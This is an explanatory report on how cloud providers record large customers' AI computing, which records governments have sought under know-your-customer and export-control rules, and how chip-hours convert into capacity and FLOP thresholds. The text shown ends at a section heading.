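# How cloud providers measure large customers' computing, and what must be reported about it

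## Renting computing power, and why governments ask about it

Developers of large AI models need thousands of specialised chips at a time, and many of them rent those chips from companies that run data centres. A firm that gives others access to chips it owns or operates is called a compute provider, where "compute" means computing power as a resource. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Providers record how much each customer uses so that they can bill for it. Since 2021, the US government in particular has tried to use such records for public purposes. It has proposed, and partly adopted, rules on who may rent computing power, what providers must find out about their customers and what providers must report.

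AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's numerical parameters, or weights. Inference means running the finished model to answer its users. Both consist mostly of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A very large training run may take 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would need about 317 years to do that. Ten thousand such chips would need between eleven and twelve days if they could all run nonstop at full speed.

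That is why developers train on clusters, large groups of chips joined by a fast network to work on one job. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the clusters behind the most advanced models had thousands to tens of thousands of chips, which the technology of the time required to be in one place. A developer can have many more chips in total than any one cluster contains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a standard for comparing others.

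The relevant kind of renting is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definition: the customer obtains processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, while the provider keeps control of the underlying machines. The legal definition in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) is similar. It covers free trials, virtual servers (slices of a physical machine that several customers share) and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. Someone who only sends questions to a finished model on a provider's servers is not renting infrastructure in this sense, because the provider has chosen the software.

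### Ways of obtaining chips

A developer may own its chips and data centres instead of renting them. Google and Meta, for example, have very large fleets of chips that their AI laboratories use. In these cases no outside firm holds a record of use, and the company can keep its own figures private unless a law requires disclosure, so outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI bases its estimates on disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of data centres. Its 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 still runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses. Heim and colleagues also count a company that uses its own chips on this scale as a compute provider, so that it cannot escape a rule by calling the use internal.

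Instead of renting chips, a customer may own them and house them in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord typically supplies space, power, cooling and a network connection. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives a typical range of 500 kilowatts to 20 megawatts for colocation sites, while the biggest cloud sites may exceed 100 megawatts. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity the tenant draws, but the tenant owns the machines and any log of what ran on them.

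Electricity is a loose guide to computing. Dividing OpenAI's disclosed power by Epoch's estimates of the company's chips gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. A full 20-megawatt site would hold some 10,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 18,000 at the second, but the landlord's meter would show the same reading for both. Such a landlord also seems to fall outside the 2021 order, whose definition depends on supplying computing resources on which the customer can run software.

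OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI reports that they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Renting at that scale usually means reserving a dedicated cluster under a negotiated contract. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the usual terms: a minimum annual spend, capacity set aside for the customer, dedicated support, and prices that outsiders often cannot see. In these cases, the provider knows its customer well. It also knows which machines the customer has, where they are and how long the customer has them, and it can take basic technical readings from them.

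A cloud provider does not ordinarily see a customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell from billing and technical data whether a large job is training or inference, and how much computing it took. The provider would need access to the code and data to establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The same company can own computing power, rent it to others and rent it from others. SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google also owns chips and rents computing power to its own customers, so a count of "Google's chips" depends on whether it includes the chips Google rents out and those it rents from others.

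Unlike a customer with a negotiated contract, an on-demand customer opens an account, picks a machine from a public price list and pays by the GPU-hour, or by the minute or second. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Mell and Grance listed self-service, with no human contact between customer and provider, as one of the defining features of cloud computing. The provider therefore knows precisely how much computing the customer uses but little about who the customer is. It has a name, a means of payment, an email address and the internet addresses from which the customer connects, and a customer with something to hide may have borrowed or invented any of them.

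Finally, a developer can rent from a reseller, a firm that rents capacity from a provider and rents it to its own customers. Suppose a provider rents 4,000 chips to a reseller, which rents 1,000 to each of four customers. The provider's records show one account with 4,000 chips, so anyone who reads only those records will misidentify the users and overestimate the size of each one. The four customers' names are in the reseller's records, and if the reseller is abroad, a government may have no easy way to request them.

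A government that wants to learn about large users of computing power has few firms to ask. Carpinelli and colleagues cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the world cloud market. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes chips the five firms keep for their own use, so their rental records would cover a smaller share.

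### Know your customer

Most proposals follow a model from banking. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require a bank to identify a client, verify the identity and watch the account for warning signs. Many countries impose these duties, and require banks to report suspicious transactions, to hinder money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The reasoning is that criminals need banks, banks routinely see money move, and a few thousand intermediaries are easier to supervise than the whole public. Heim and colleagues point to airlines as a second precedent, since they must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. The analogy suits cloud computing in that far fewer providers can support the most advanced AI work than there are banks. It is weaker in that a bank transfer shows the sum and the two parties, which is much of what an investigator wants to know, while a rental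 record shows the account and the amount of machine time but does not show what the machines produced. Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that, as late as October 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

### Three purposes

Governments have wanted information about cloud customers so they can stop malicious cyber activity, enforce export controls on chips, and monitor the development of very capable AI models. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, saw all three aims in a single US draft rule.

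Cyberattacks were the first reason governments asked about rented computing power. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia entered the networks of the US and allied governments, in part by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021. According to the order, foreign attackers rent American servers, then move elsewhere and destroy the evidence before officials can complete the legal process. It also said that foreign resellers make the attackers even harder to detect. The Trump administration therefore wanted providers to keep a record of each foreign customer's name, national identification number, address, means and source of payment, e-mail and telephone details, and the internet address, date and time of each access.

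That list includes no measure of computing. An attacker may need only one small server, and a free trial is enough. This purpose also doesn't require a provider to send the government anything unprompted. The Department of Commerce's 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists making law-enforcement requests easier as a reason to keep the records, so the provider can hold them until an investigator asks.

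Renting also creates a problem for export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading chip importers as data centres there began to serve customers in China.

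To enforce such a control, an official needs to know where the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) are. A billing address in Singapore does not establish this. The amount of computing also matters, but only above a certain level. Egan and Heim argued that a Chinese company's use of a few advanced chips is not a strategic concern, and that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones because the provider can see how much each customer is using and can cut off access at any time.

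The third purpose is to notice when somebody is developing a very capable model. Officials and researchers fear that such models could help an attacker write malicious code or a novice design a biological weapon, and capability has tended to grow with the computing used in training. President Biden explained in a message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, that his order of October 2023 placed record-keeping and reporting requirements on foreign customers' use of US infrastructure, including its use to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The facts that matter most for this purpose are how much computing a customer uses and what for. The customer's nationality ought to matter less, since it does not determine how dangerous a model is.

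Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law on foreign threats, according to the introduction to the draft rule on Justia (2024). The duties they planned for cloud providers concerned foreign customers. Heim and colleagues proposed keeping records on domestic customers too, if their use exceeded a high threshold.

What a customer uses the computing for is also the hardest of these facts to get from a provider. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. A large total on one customer's account could therefore come from a large training run, many small ones, or a popular product. Allison and Triolo expected that providers would have to ask customers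 how they trained and tested a model, and would depend on the answers. They also thought it unclear whether the resulting data would let policymakers judge the risk.

In an invented example, a company registered in Singapore, with a parent in Shanghai, rents 2,000 chips for thirty days to adapt an existing model. An investigator of cyber attacks would want the payment details and connection logs, and the number of chips would not matter. The parent in Shanghai would be decisive for an export-control official, but the provider may never have asked about it. An official watching for very capable models would start with the amount of computing. At 10^15 FLOP a second for each chip, the rental comes to at most 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of 10^25. If 10^25 were the level of concern, this official could set the case aside without knowing the customer's name. The provider's billing system would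 be most useful for estimating the amount of computing and least useful for identifying the parent company.

### Main dates

- **19 January 2021:** President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, which directs the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US IaaS providers.
- **October 2023:** Egan and Heim propose a KYC scheme for compute providers, with a threshold in total computing operations.
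- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which calls for providers to report foreign customers' training of large AI models.
- **29 January 2024:** The Commerce Department publishes a draft rule to carry out both orders.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the 2023 order, as a note in the U.S. Code records.
- **November 2026:** BIS issues a rule that requires licences where data centres abroad give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to large amounts of computing power.

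## What a cloud provider meters and which records it keeps

Suppose an AI developer rents 4,096 H100 chips from a large cloud provider for 60 days. To bill the developer correctly, the provider has to know which machines the developer had, when and at what price. It therefore keeps usage records, which show which account held which resource, where and for how long. The provider also collects telemetry to keep the machines working. Telemetry consists of automatic readings from running hardware, such as power draw and chip activity.

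### From request to invoice

To rent the machines, the developer signs in to its account and chooses a machine type, a region, the number of machines and the dates. At this scale it would normally reserve the machines, since it could not count on finding 4,096 free chips on the day. The provider sets the machines aside, gives the reservation an identifier and attaches it to the account. According to *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) manual, charging starts when the reservation is in place, or on an agreed later date, and continues for as long as the account holds the reservation.

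The developer still has to start the machines. Providers call a running virtual or physical server an "instance". H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so 4,096 chips would mean 512 instances. Each instance has its own identifier, and the provider logs when it starts and stops. AWS charges by the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds.

The billing system turns these events into usage records, which large customers can export and analyse. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* describes an export that divides long use into hourly windows, so a server that runs for 60 days produces at least 1,440 entries. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* lets the customer choose between hourly, daily and monthly lines, and between one line for each machine and a combined total. The developer's 512 servers would produce at least 737,280 lines over 60 days with the most detailed settings,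 but could produce only a few lines a month with the least detailed.

The system then multiplies each quantity by a rate, applies discounts and credits, and puts the charges on a monthly invoice. An invoice does not always match that month's usage. Google Cloud warns that usage from the end of a month may go on the next month's invoice if it is reported late. When Google finds an error, it keeps the old entry and adds new ones. In its example, a customer pays $10 for usage on 1 January, and Google later reduces the charge to $5. The February invoice then has two extra lines, for minus $10 and $5, both dated 1 January. Adding up computing by invoice month will therefore give a different total from adding it up by date of use. The date of use is the better guide to how much computing the customer had in a given month, but that month's total can still change after the invoice has gone out.

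Prepayment separates payment from use even further. AWS sells "Capacity Blocks", reservations of machine-learning servers for a fixed period, and collects the full price at purchase. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, later bills list used and unused hours separately, but the unused hours are free and the used hours cost extra only if the customer runs a premium operating system. If a customer buys a block in December for use in January, December's bill shows the large payment and January's shows many hours at little or no cost. An official who searched January's bills for heavy spending would miss this use. The reservation identifier appears in both months, so an analyst can use it to match the payment to the hours.

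### The fields that matter

AWS's export has 125 possible columns, many of which concern prices, discounts and tax. Only a few are needed to estimate how much computing a customer used. The table lists their names at AWS and Google, as defined in AWS's *Line item details* and Google's documentation, and in FOCUS, an open format for billing data.

| Fact | AWS | Google Cloud | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
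| Account | Usage account ID | Billing account ID, project ID | Billing account ID |
| Type of resource | Usage type | SKU description, machine specification | SKU |
| Individual machine | Resource ID (optional) | Resource global name | Resource ID |
| Place | Availability zone | Region, zone | Availability zone |
| Quantity | Usage amount | Usage amount and unit | Consumed quantity and unit |
| Times | Usage start and end date | Usage start and end time | Charge period |
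| Reservation | Reservation identifier and status | Reservation name, unused-reservation flag | Capacity reservation ID and status |

An availability zone is a subdivision of a region. An SKU is a code in the provider's catalogue.

None of these columns gives the number of AI chips directly. An AWS usage type such as "USW2-BoxUsage:m2.2xlarge" combines a region code (here, Oregon) with a server model, and an analyst has to look up the model to learn how many chips it contains. Google can charge for a machine's processor cores, memory and GPUs on separate lines, so the analyst must pick out the GPU lines before adding anything up. Some fields also contain text written by customers, such as the names and labels they give machines on Google, and these may not match what the machine is doing. For example, a machine named "training-run-7" may be running a chatbot.

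The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification 1.4* (2026), short for FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, defines a common set of columns so that companies buying from several clouds can compare their bills without learning each provider's vocabulary. The foundation's *FOCUS spec v1.3* (2025) already had columns for the account, the availability zone and the reservation. This format would be an obvious place to start for a government that wanted data from several providers, though the providers' files still differ. The foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* requires any provider that offers reservations to include a column separating used from unused capacity. According to Microsoft's *conformance summary*, the company's export, based on a preview of version 1.2, lacks that column, the reservation identifier and the availability zone. Users can rebuild the two reservation columns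 from other fields.

FOCUS also began as a tool for the customer's accountants. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) explains that before version 1.4, the main dataset covered what a customer used but not what was on the invoice, and accounts departments could not always connect the two. The new version adds a dataset for invoice lines. It also replaces the older "provider" and "publisher" columns with separate names for the service provider, the host provider and the invoice issuer. These names help an analyst trace a resale from the bill up to the owner of the machines, but not from the owner down to the end user, because none of them belongs to a customer. TechTarget reported that the next version, 1.5, was due in December 2026.

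The account column needs careful reading because one customer can have many accounts. An AWS customer can group its accounts into an organisation, whose management account receives all members' usage data. A member account can access only its own data, and only for the period since it joined. AWS also lets accounts share a reservation, so one account can own it while a second pays for the unused part and others run machines in it. The owner can be traced because the reservation identifier contains its account number, but anyone who reads only the payer's records may see the idle capacity and none of the work done in the reservation.

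Resellers can also make it harder for a provider to tell who is using its chips. Google lets a reseller open subaccounts under its main billing account, and the export lists the subaccount's number instead of the reseller's. If a reseller opens one for each of its four customers, Google can see four users of 1,000 chips each instead of one user of 4,000, but it still relies on the reseller for the customers' names.

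### Allocation and use

Cloud providers bill for the computing capacity allocated to a customer, including capacity the customer doesn't use. AWS charges for reserved servers at the ordinary on-demand rate even if the customer never starts them. In its example, a customer reserves 20 servers, runs 15, and pays for 15 active servers and 5 unused ones. In a sample query in Google's documentation, two projects that share a reservation use 14,551 and 7,347 seconds of processor-core time, and 7,936 seconds go unused. The unused time is 27% of the total and costs the same per second as the time used.

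This makes sense commercially, because the provider cannot rent a reserved machine to anyone else. It also makes the chip-hour the natural unit for measuring large rentals. A chip-hour is one AI chip allocated to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle.

Providers mark part of the difference between allocation and use. AWS (2025) announced labels that divide the lines for a reservation into Reserved, Used and Unused, by hour and by machine. "Reserved" is the total of the other two, so adding up all three counts every machine twice. The labels are available everywhere except in AWS's China regions and its US government cloud. Google has a flag for capacity that a customer reserved but did not use.

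"Used" here means only that the customer started the server. If engineers spend a week looking for a bug while 512 servers are switched on, all of those hours count as used. The word "utilization" can also mislead. AWS uses it for the share of reserved capacity on which the customer runs machines, while AI engineers use it for the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. A reservation could therefore have a utilization of 100% in the billing sense while its chips did no arithmetic. "Consumed" in FOCUS can cause similar confusion. The FinOps Foundation's *Consumed Quantity* defines that column as the metered volume of a resource or service, which for a rented server would normally be time.

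An invoice also doesn't show what the customer ran. The closest thing in AWS's export is the "Operation" column, which lists a rented server as "RunInstances". This entry means that the customer ran a server, and it would be the same for training a language model, forecasting the weather or rendering a film.

Within these limits, billing records are strong evidence of how many chips an account held and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter this data, because the provider's own systems generate it. The records are weak evidence of everything else, including personal information, much of which a customer can invent.

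### How long the records last

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they set different retention periods for different kinds of record, depending on the record's sensitivity and the business or legal reason for having it. Invoices support a company's accounts and tax returns, so providers have reason to keep them for years. Providers also share some records with others, such as fraud-detection firms, marketing contractors and governments that make an enforceable request.

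The customer's copy is less dependable. Google's detailed export includes data from no earlier than the start of the month before the customer first turns it on, and with some storage locations only from the day it is turned on. If the customer turns the export off and on again, data from the period between may be missing. AWS's reservation columns contain data only from 1 November 2025. An AWS account that leaves an organisation can still read its old exports if it has access to the storage that holds them. A customer's missing export therefore doesn't prove that the provider has lost the underlying record, which it needed to send the bill.

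Providers probably delete telemetry sooner than billing records, or keep only averages, because there is so much of it. A provider that took a reading from each of 4,096 chips every ten seconds for 60 days would collect about 2.1 billion readings of power draw alone, compared with 737,280 hourly billing lines for the whole rental. Most of those readings have little commercial value once an engineer has dealt with a fault. An investigator who asks a year later may find complete invoices but no detailed telemetry, unless somebody asked the provider in advance to preserve it.

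### Readings from the hardware

Data-centre operators collect telemetry because large clusters break down. They watch power draw to avoid overloading a circuit, and temperature because a hot chip slows down or switches off. Memory errors can show that a chip is about to fail, and traffic between servers shows where the network is congested. Chip activity helps operators find a machine that is delaying the rest of a job.

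Heim and colleagues sort this information by how close it comes to the customer's work:

- **The cluster:** Power consumption and network traffic between servers. Providers already collect these readings to monitor and maintain the service.
- **The server, or "node":** How busy the chips' cores are and how much of the memory's bandwidth the work takes up. Tools for this exist, and some providers use them.
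- **The workload:** Code, data and the settings of a training run. Providers typically cannot inspect or keep these, because they have designed their services that way.

In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers, large and small, reported that they often collected readings at the first two levels and used them to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have also published research based on readings from their own clusters. This shows that providers can collect the data, but six interviews are too few to establish how many do, and Heim and colleagues give only a tentative answer on server-level readings.

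A customer can also influence telemetry more easily than its bill. To disguise its work, it can change how the work loads the chips and the network, though this would probably slow the work down. It can avoid the hourly charge only by giving up the machine.

The two layers also raise different privacy questions. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told the US government that controls on rented computing need not sacrifice privacy, because providers already collect usage figures for billing. The argument is persuasive for the number of chips and hours, although giving those figures to an official goes further than using them to send a bill. It is less persuasive for telemetry, because some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data even if nobody looked at the data itself, as Heim and colleagues acknowledged a few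 months later.

### Where the provider sees less

On a virtual server, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's, but with bare-metal rental the provider has no software on the main processor. It can still measure power at the rack and traffic at the network switches, and most servers have a small separate controller that reports temperatures and faults. To read chip activity, it would usually need the customer to install or permit a monitoring program. The same can be true of a virtual server if the provider has given the customer's operating system direct control of the chips. Billing stays the same in either case.

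When a customer runs its own scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which machines and when, the provider can't see the list of jobs. If the provider operates the scheduler, some of this information can reach the billing data. Google's export can divide the cost of its Kubernetes service, which schedules software across many machines, by cluster and by "namespace", a subdivision that often corresponds to a team or project. The customer has to turn this feature on. AWS can similarly divide the cost of one server among the containers (software packages) that run on it. But a large AI developer may rent plain servers and install its own scheduler. The provider then sees, for example, 512 servers that stay on for weeks, while the developer's logs contain the names, sizes and start times of perhaps thousands of jobs.

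Confidential computing adds a technical barrier by using hardware to encrypt and isolate the customer's data in memory, so that even the provider's administrators cannot read it. Under ordinary terms the provider has already agreed not to look at the customer's code and data, so the main change is that it no longer can. The provider can still measure hours, power and traffic volume from outside. It may lose detailed activity readings, because these can leak information about the protected data, which gives designers a reason to switch them off. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, the same hardware might also help oversight by letting a customer prove one fact about its work, such as which data it used for training, without revealing the rest.

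### Who holds which record

The building owner, the cloud provider, the reseller and the customer each have part of the information. The table assumes that they are four separate firms, but a provider that owns its data centre has the information in both of the first two rows.

| Holder | Identity of the user | Machines and time | Hardware readings | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | The tenant on the lease | Space and power under contract | Total power and cooling | Nothing |
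| Provider | Account holder, payment details, connection addresses | Each machine and reservation, by time and place | Power, temperature and traffic; chip activity in some cases | Normally only what it can infer |
| Reseller | Its own customers' names and payment details | How it divided the capacity among them | What the provider passes on, or its own monitoring | Normally little, unless it also runs the customer's software |
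| Customer | Its staff and anyone else it lets in | Exported usage records, if it turned them on | Chip activity from its own tools | Job logs, code, data and results |

To reconstruct the full history of one job, an investigator would have to combine records from the provider, the customer and any reseller. The investigator would need to match the provider's instance identifiers to the machines in the customer's job logs, and a reseller would have to identify which customer had those instances that day. The customer has the most informative records but may also have the strongest reason to withhold or edit them. The provider's records are less informative and are useful mainly for checking the customer's claims.

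### The 4,096-chip rental

Say the developer's reservation runs for 60 days, from 20 January to 20 March 2026. The calculation is 4,096 chips × 24 hours × 60 days, or 5,898,240 chip-hours. Say also that the developer isn't ready at the start and switches the servers on six days late. With hourly detail, the rental leaves these records:

- One reservation, with its identifier, account, type of server, zone, and start and end times.
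- At least 512 instance identifiers, each with start and stop times. If the developer replaces an instance because of a fault, there will be more.
- 737,280 server-hours of reserved capacity. The provider labels 663,552 as used and 73,728 as unused, which correspond to 5,308,416 and 589,824 chip-hours.
- Usage for three billing months: 1,179,648 chip-hours in January, 2,752,512 in February and 1,966,080 in March.
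- Readings of power, temperature and network traffic, for as long as the provider keeps them.

Each month contains less than half of the total, so an analyst looking for large users has to follow the reservation across all three months. Counting only the hours in use would give a figure 10% below the allocation.

An official could learn from the billing records that this account had 512 servers of a known type in a known place, and that somebody switched them on six days late, but not how hard the chips worked over the remaining 54 days. How hard they worked determines how many FLOP the developer got from its chip-hours, and depends on the developer's software and how often the work stopped.

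The official also couldn't tell how many jobs the servers were running, because the hourly entries would be the same for one training run, several smaller ones or a finished model serving users. If the provider still had its network readings, they might show whether all 512 servers were exchanging data. The zone on the bill shows only that the servers were in the same area.

The account may also belong to a reseller rather than the firm or firms that did the work. Even if one developer used all 4,096 chips, it might have rented another 4,096 from a different provider during the same 60 days. Neither provider would have a record of the other's rental, so an official would need both sets of records, and proof that the two accounts belonged to the same firm, before adding the rentals together.

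## Turning usage records into a quantity of computing, and how wrong it can be

The provider's records for the 4,096-chip rental total 5,898,240 chip-hours. Governments usually use other units for the thresholds above which computing must be reported or licensed, so an official has to convert the chip-hours before comparing the rental with a threshold.

### Four quantities

A threshold can refer to the capacity a customer holds at one time, chip-hours, total operations, money, or electricity.

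Capacity is the combined speed a customer's chips would reach if they all ran at full speed at once. US export controls measure it in aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance. A customer with 4,096 chips crosses a low capacity threshold in the first minute, before it has trained anything, so officials can act early. But capacity doesn't depend on the length of the rental, so a threshold can include a customer who needs a large cluster for one afternoon and leave out one who runs a slightly smaller cluster for years.

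Chip-hours account for time, and an analyst can read them off the usage records with almost no guesswork. But an hour on a fast chip counts the same as an hour on a slow one. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a limit of a million chip-hours would allow far more computing on B200s, and it would become looser with each new generation of chips.

Cumulative operations, in FLOP, are the closest of the four measures to what officials who monitor AI models care about, but the hardest to apply to a provider's records. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that the computing used in training tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check it. They also say that the link with capability has weakened, because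 newer models gain some of their ability from computing used while answering a question. A threshold based on training misses those gains.

Spending and electricity use are indirect measures of computing. The same rental would cost the developer $11.8 million at $2 per chip-hour and $17.7 million at $3, so a spending threshold would favour customers with good discounts. Electricity is more useful for finding sites than for finding customers. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At the earlier ratios of power to chips, based on Epoch AI's data, a 10-megawatt site could hold roughly 5,300 to 9,100 H100-equivalents. A tenant with 758 H100s would draw only about 1.4 megawatts at the higher ratio, and some training runs need much less. BLOOM, a large open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an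 average of 150 kilowatts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026).

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (aggregate TPP) | Add up the TPP of all chips held at one time | Large clusters, from the first day | Smaller clusters in use for a long time |
| Chip-hours | Chips × hours | Large or long rentals | Differences in speed between chips |
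| Cumulative operations (FLOP) | Chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation | Large training runs, whether fast or slow | Ability gained after training |
| Money or megawatts | Amount billed, or power drawn | Big spenders and big sites | Discounts, efficient chips and small tenants |

### Calculating capacity

The formula for one chip is:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length**

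The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. To count operations, the regulation takes the rate at which a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and counts each such step as two operations. AI developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

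Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A plain count of operations per second depends on which format is used. For example, Executive Order 14110 set a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second, together with a minimum network speed, for reports on large clusters. About 101,000 H100s would reach that capacity with 16-bit numbers, but half as many would reach it with 8-bit numbers.

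The 4,096 rented chips have an aggregate TPP of about 64.8 million. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule is 12 million. BIS did not convert that threshold into numbers of chips, but a National Law Review article by lawyers estimated that a customer would exceed it with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s.

Converting TPP back into FLOP can give the wrong figure. The article's estimate for a B300 is 54,000. Dividing by 16 suggests a peak of 3,375 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with B300s, gives the peak as 2,250 trillion. This is probably because export rules use whichever number format gives a chip its highest TPP, and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. An official who worked backwards from TPP would overestimate the chip's 16-bit speed by 50%.

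### Calculating operations

For cumulative operations the formula is:

**Operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieves. The rental lasts 5,184,000 seconds, so at peak speed the chips would perform 4,096 × 5,184,000 × 989.5 trillion operations, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No real training run reaches peak speed, so the next table gives the result for several levels of utilisation, first for the whole rental and then without the six days before the developer switched the servers on.

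| Utilisation | All 60 days | 54 days in use |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 8.4 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 56% | 1.18 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^25 |

The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Estimates from the same invoice can fall above or below that threshold. Over the full 60 days, the developer would cross it at 47.6% utilisation. At 50%, the developer would cross it only if the official counts the six idle days.

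A provider can still rule out some customers without knowing their utilisation. Even at full speed, 4,096 H100s need about 28.5 days to perform 10^25 16-bit operations, so a customer that had them for three weeks and used 16-bit numbers can't have crossed the threshold on that cluster. With 8-bit numbers, the cluster could reach the threshold in about half the time.

### Capacity and operations select different customers

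A customer with 758 H100s has just over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and need 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A customer that kept them for only one day would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.3% of 10^25, but would still have held more than 12,000,000 TPP.

A customer with 757 H100s is below the capacity threshold, but if it runs them for two years at the same utilisation, it will perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the EU's figure. The two measures can therefore give very different results, although in practice few developers would want to spend two years on one model, because chips and methods improve so quickly.

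The gap also depends on the chip. The 223 B300s that together exceed 12,000,000 TPP would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP if they ran 16-bit training at the 21% utilisation achieved for Beam. That is nearly three times as long as the 758 H100s would take, although both groups have almost the same aggregate TPP.

A capacity threshold therefore suits export controls better than monitoring of individual models. It limits what a foreign company can do at any one time, and an official can apply it with little more than a list of chips. To tell whether a particular model took 10^25 operations, officials need a running total and must know which of the customer's jobs to count.

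### Published figures for utilisation

Developers usually report "model FLOPs utilization" (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that engineers calculate it by working out how many operations the model needs for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplying that by the number of tokens processed per second, and dividing the result by the chips' peak speed. They do not need to read anything from the hardware.

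The results vary by more than a factor of two and a half. Meta's Llama 3.1 achieved 38–43% of peak on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). At those rates, the 4,096-chip rental would come to between 8.0 and 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56% of peak. Beam's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, reached 21% in steady running. These figures come from different models, chips and cluster sizes, so their average would not be a reliable guide to the rate of a customer who has not been asked for it.

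An analyst also needs to check which maximum speed a utilization percentage is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* gives a second figure of 70% for the same runs, measured against a practical maximum because chips cannot reach their theoretical peak even on ideal work. An engineering handbook puts the H100's practical maximum at 794.5 trillion operations per second. Both percentages are correct, but multiplying the theoretical peak by 70% would overestimate the computing by about a quarter.

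Monitoring tools report another "GPU utilization", which is roughly the share of time the chip was doing something. It can stay high while MFU drops if the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. Generating text for users often involves a lot of this data movement, so if the rented servers were running a chatbot, 40% would probably be much too high an estimate of MFU.

### Other sources of error

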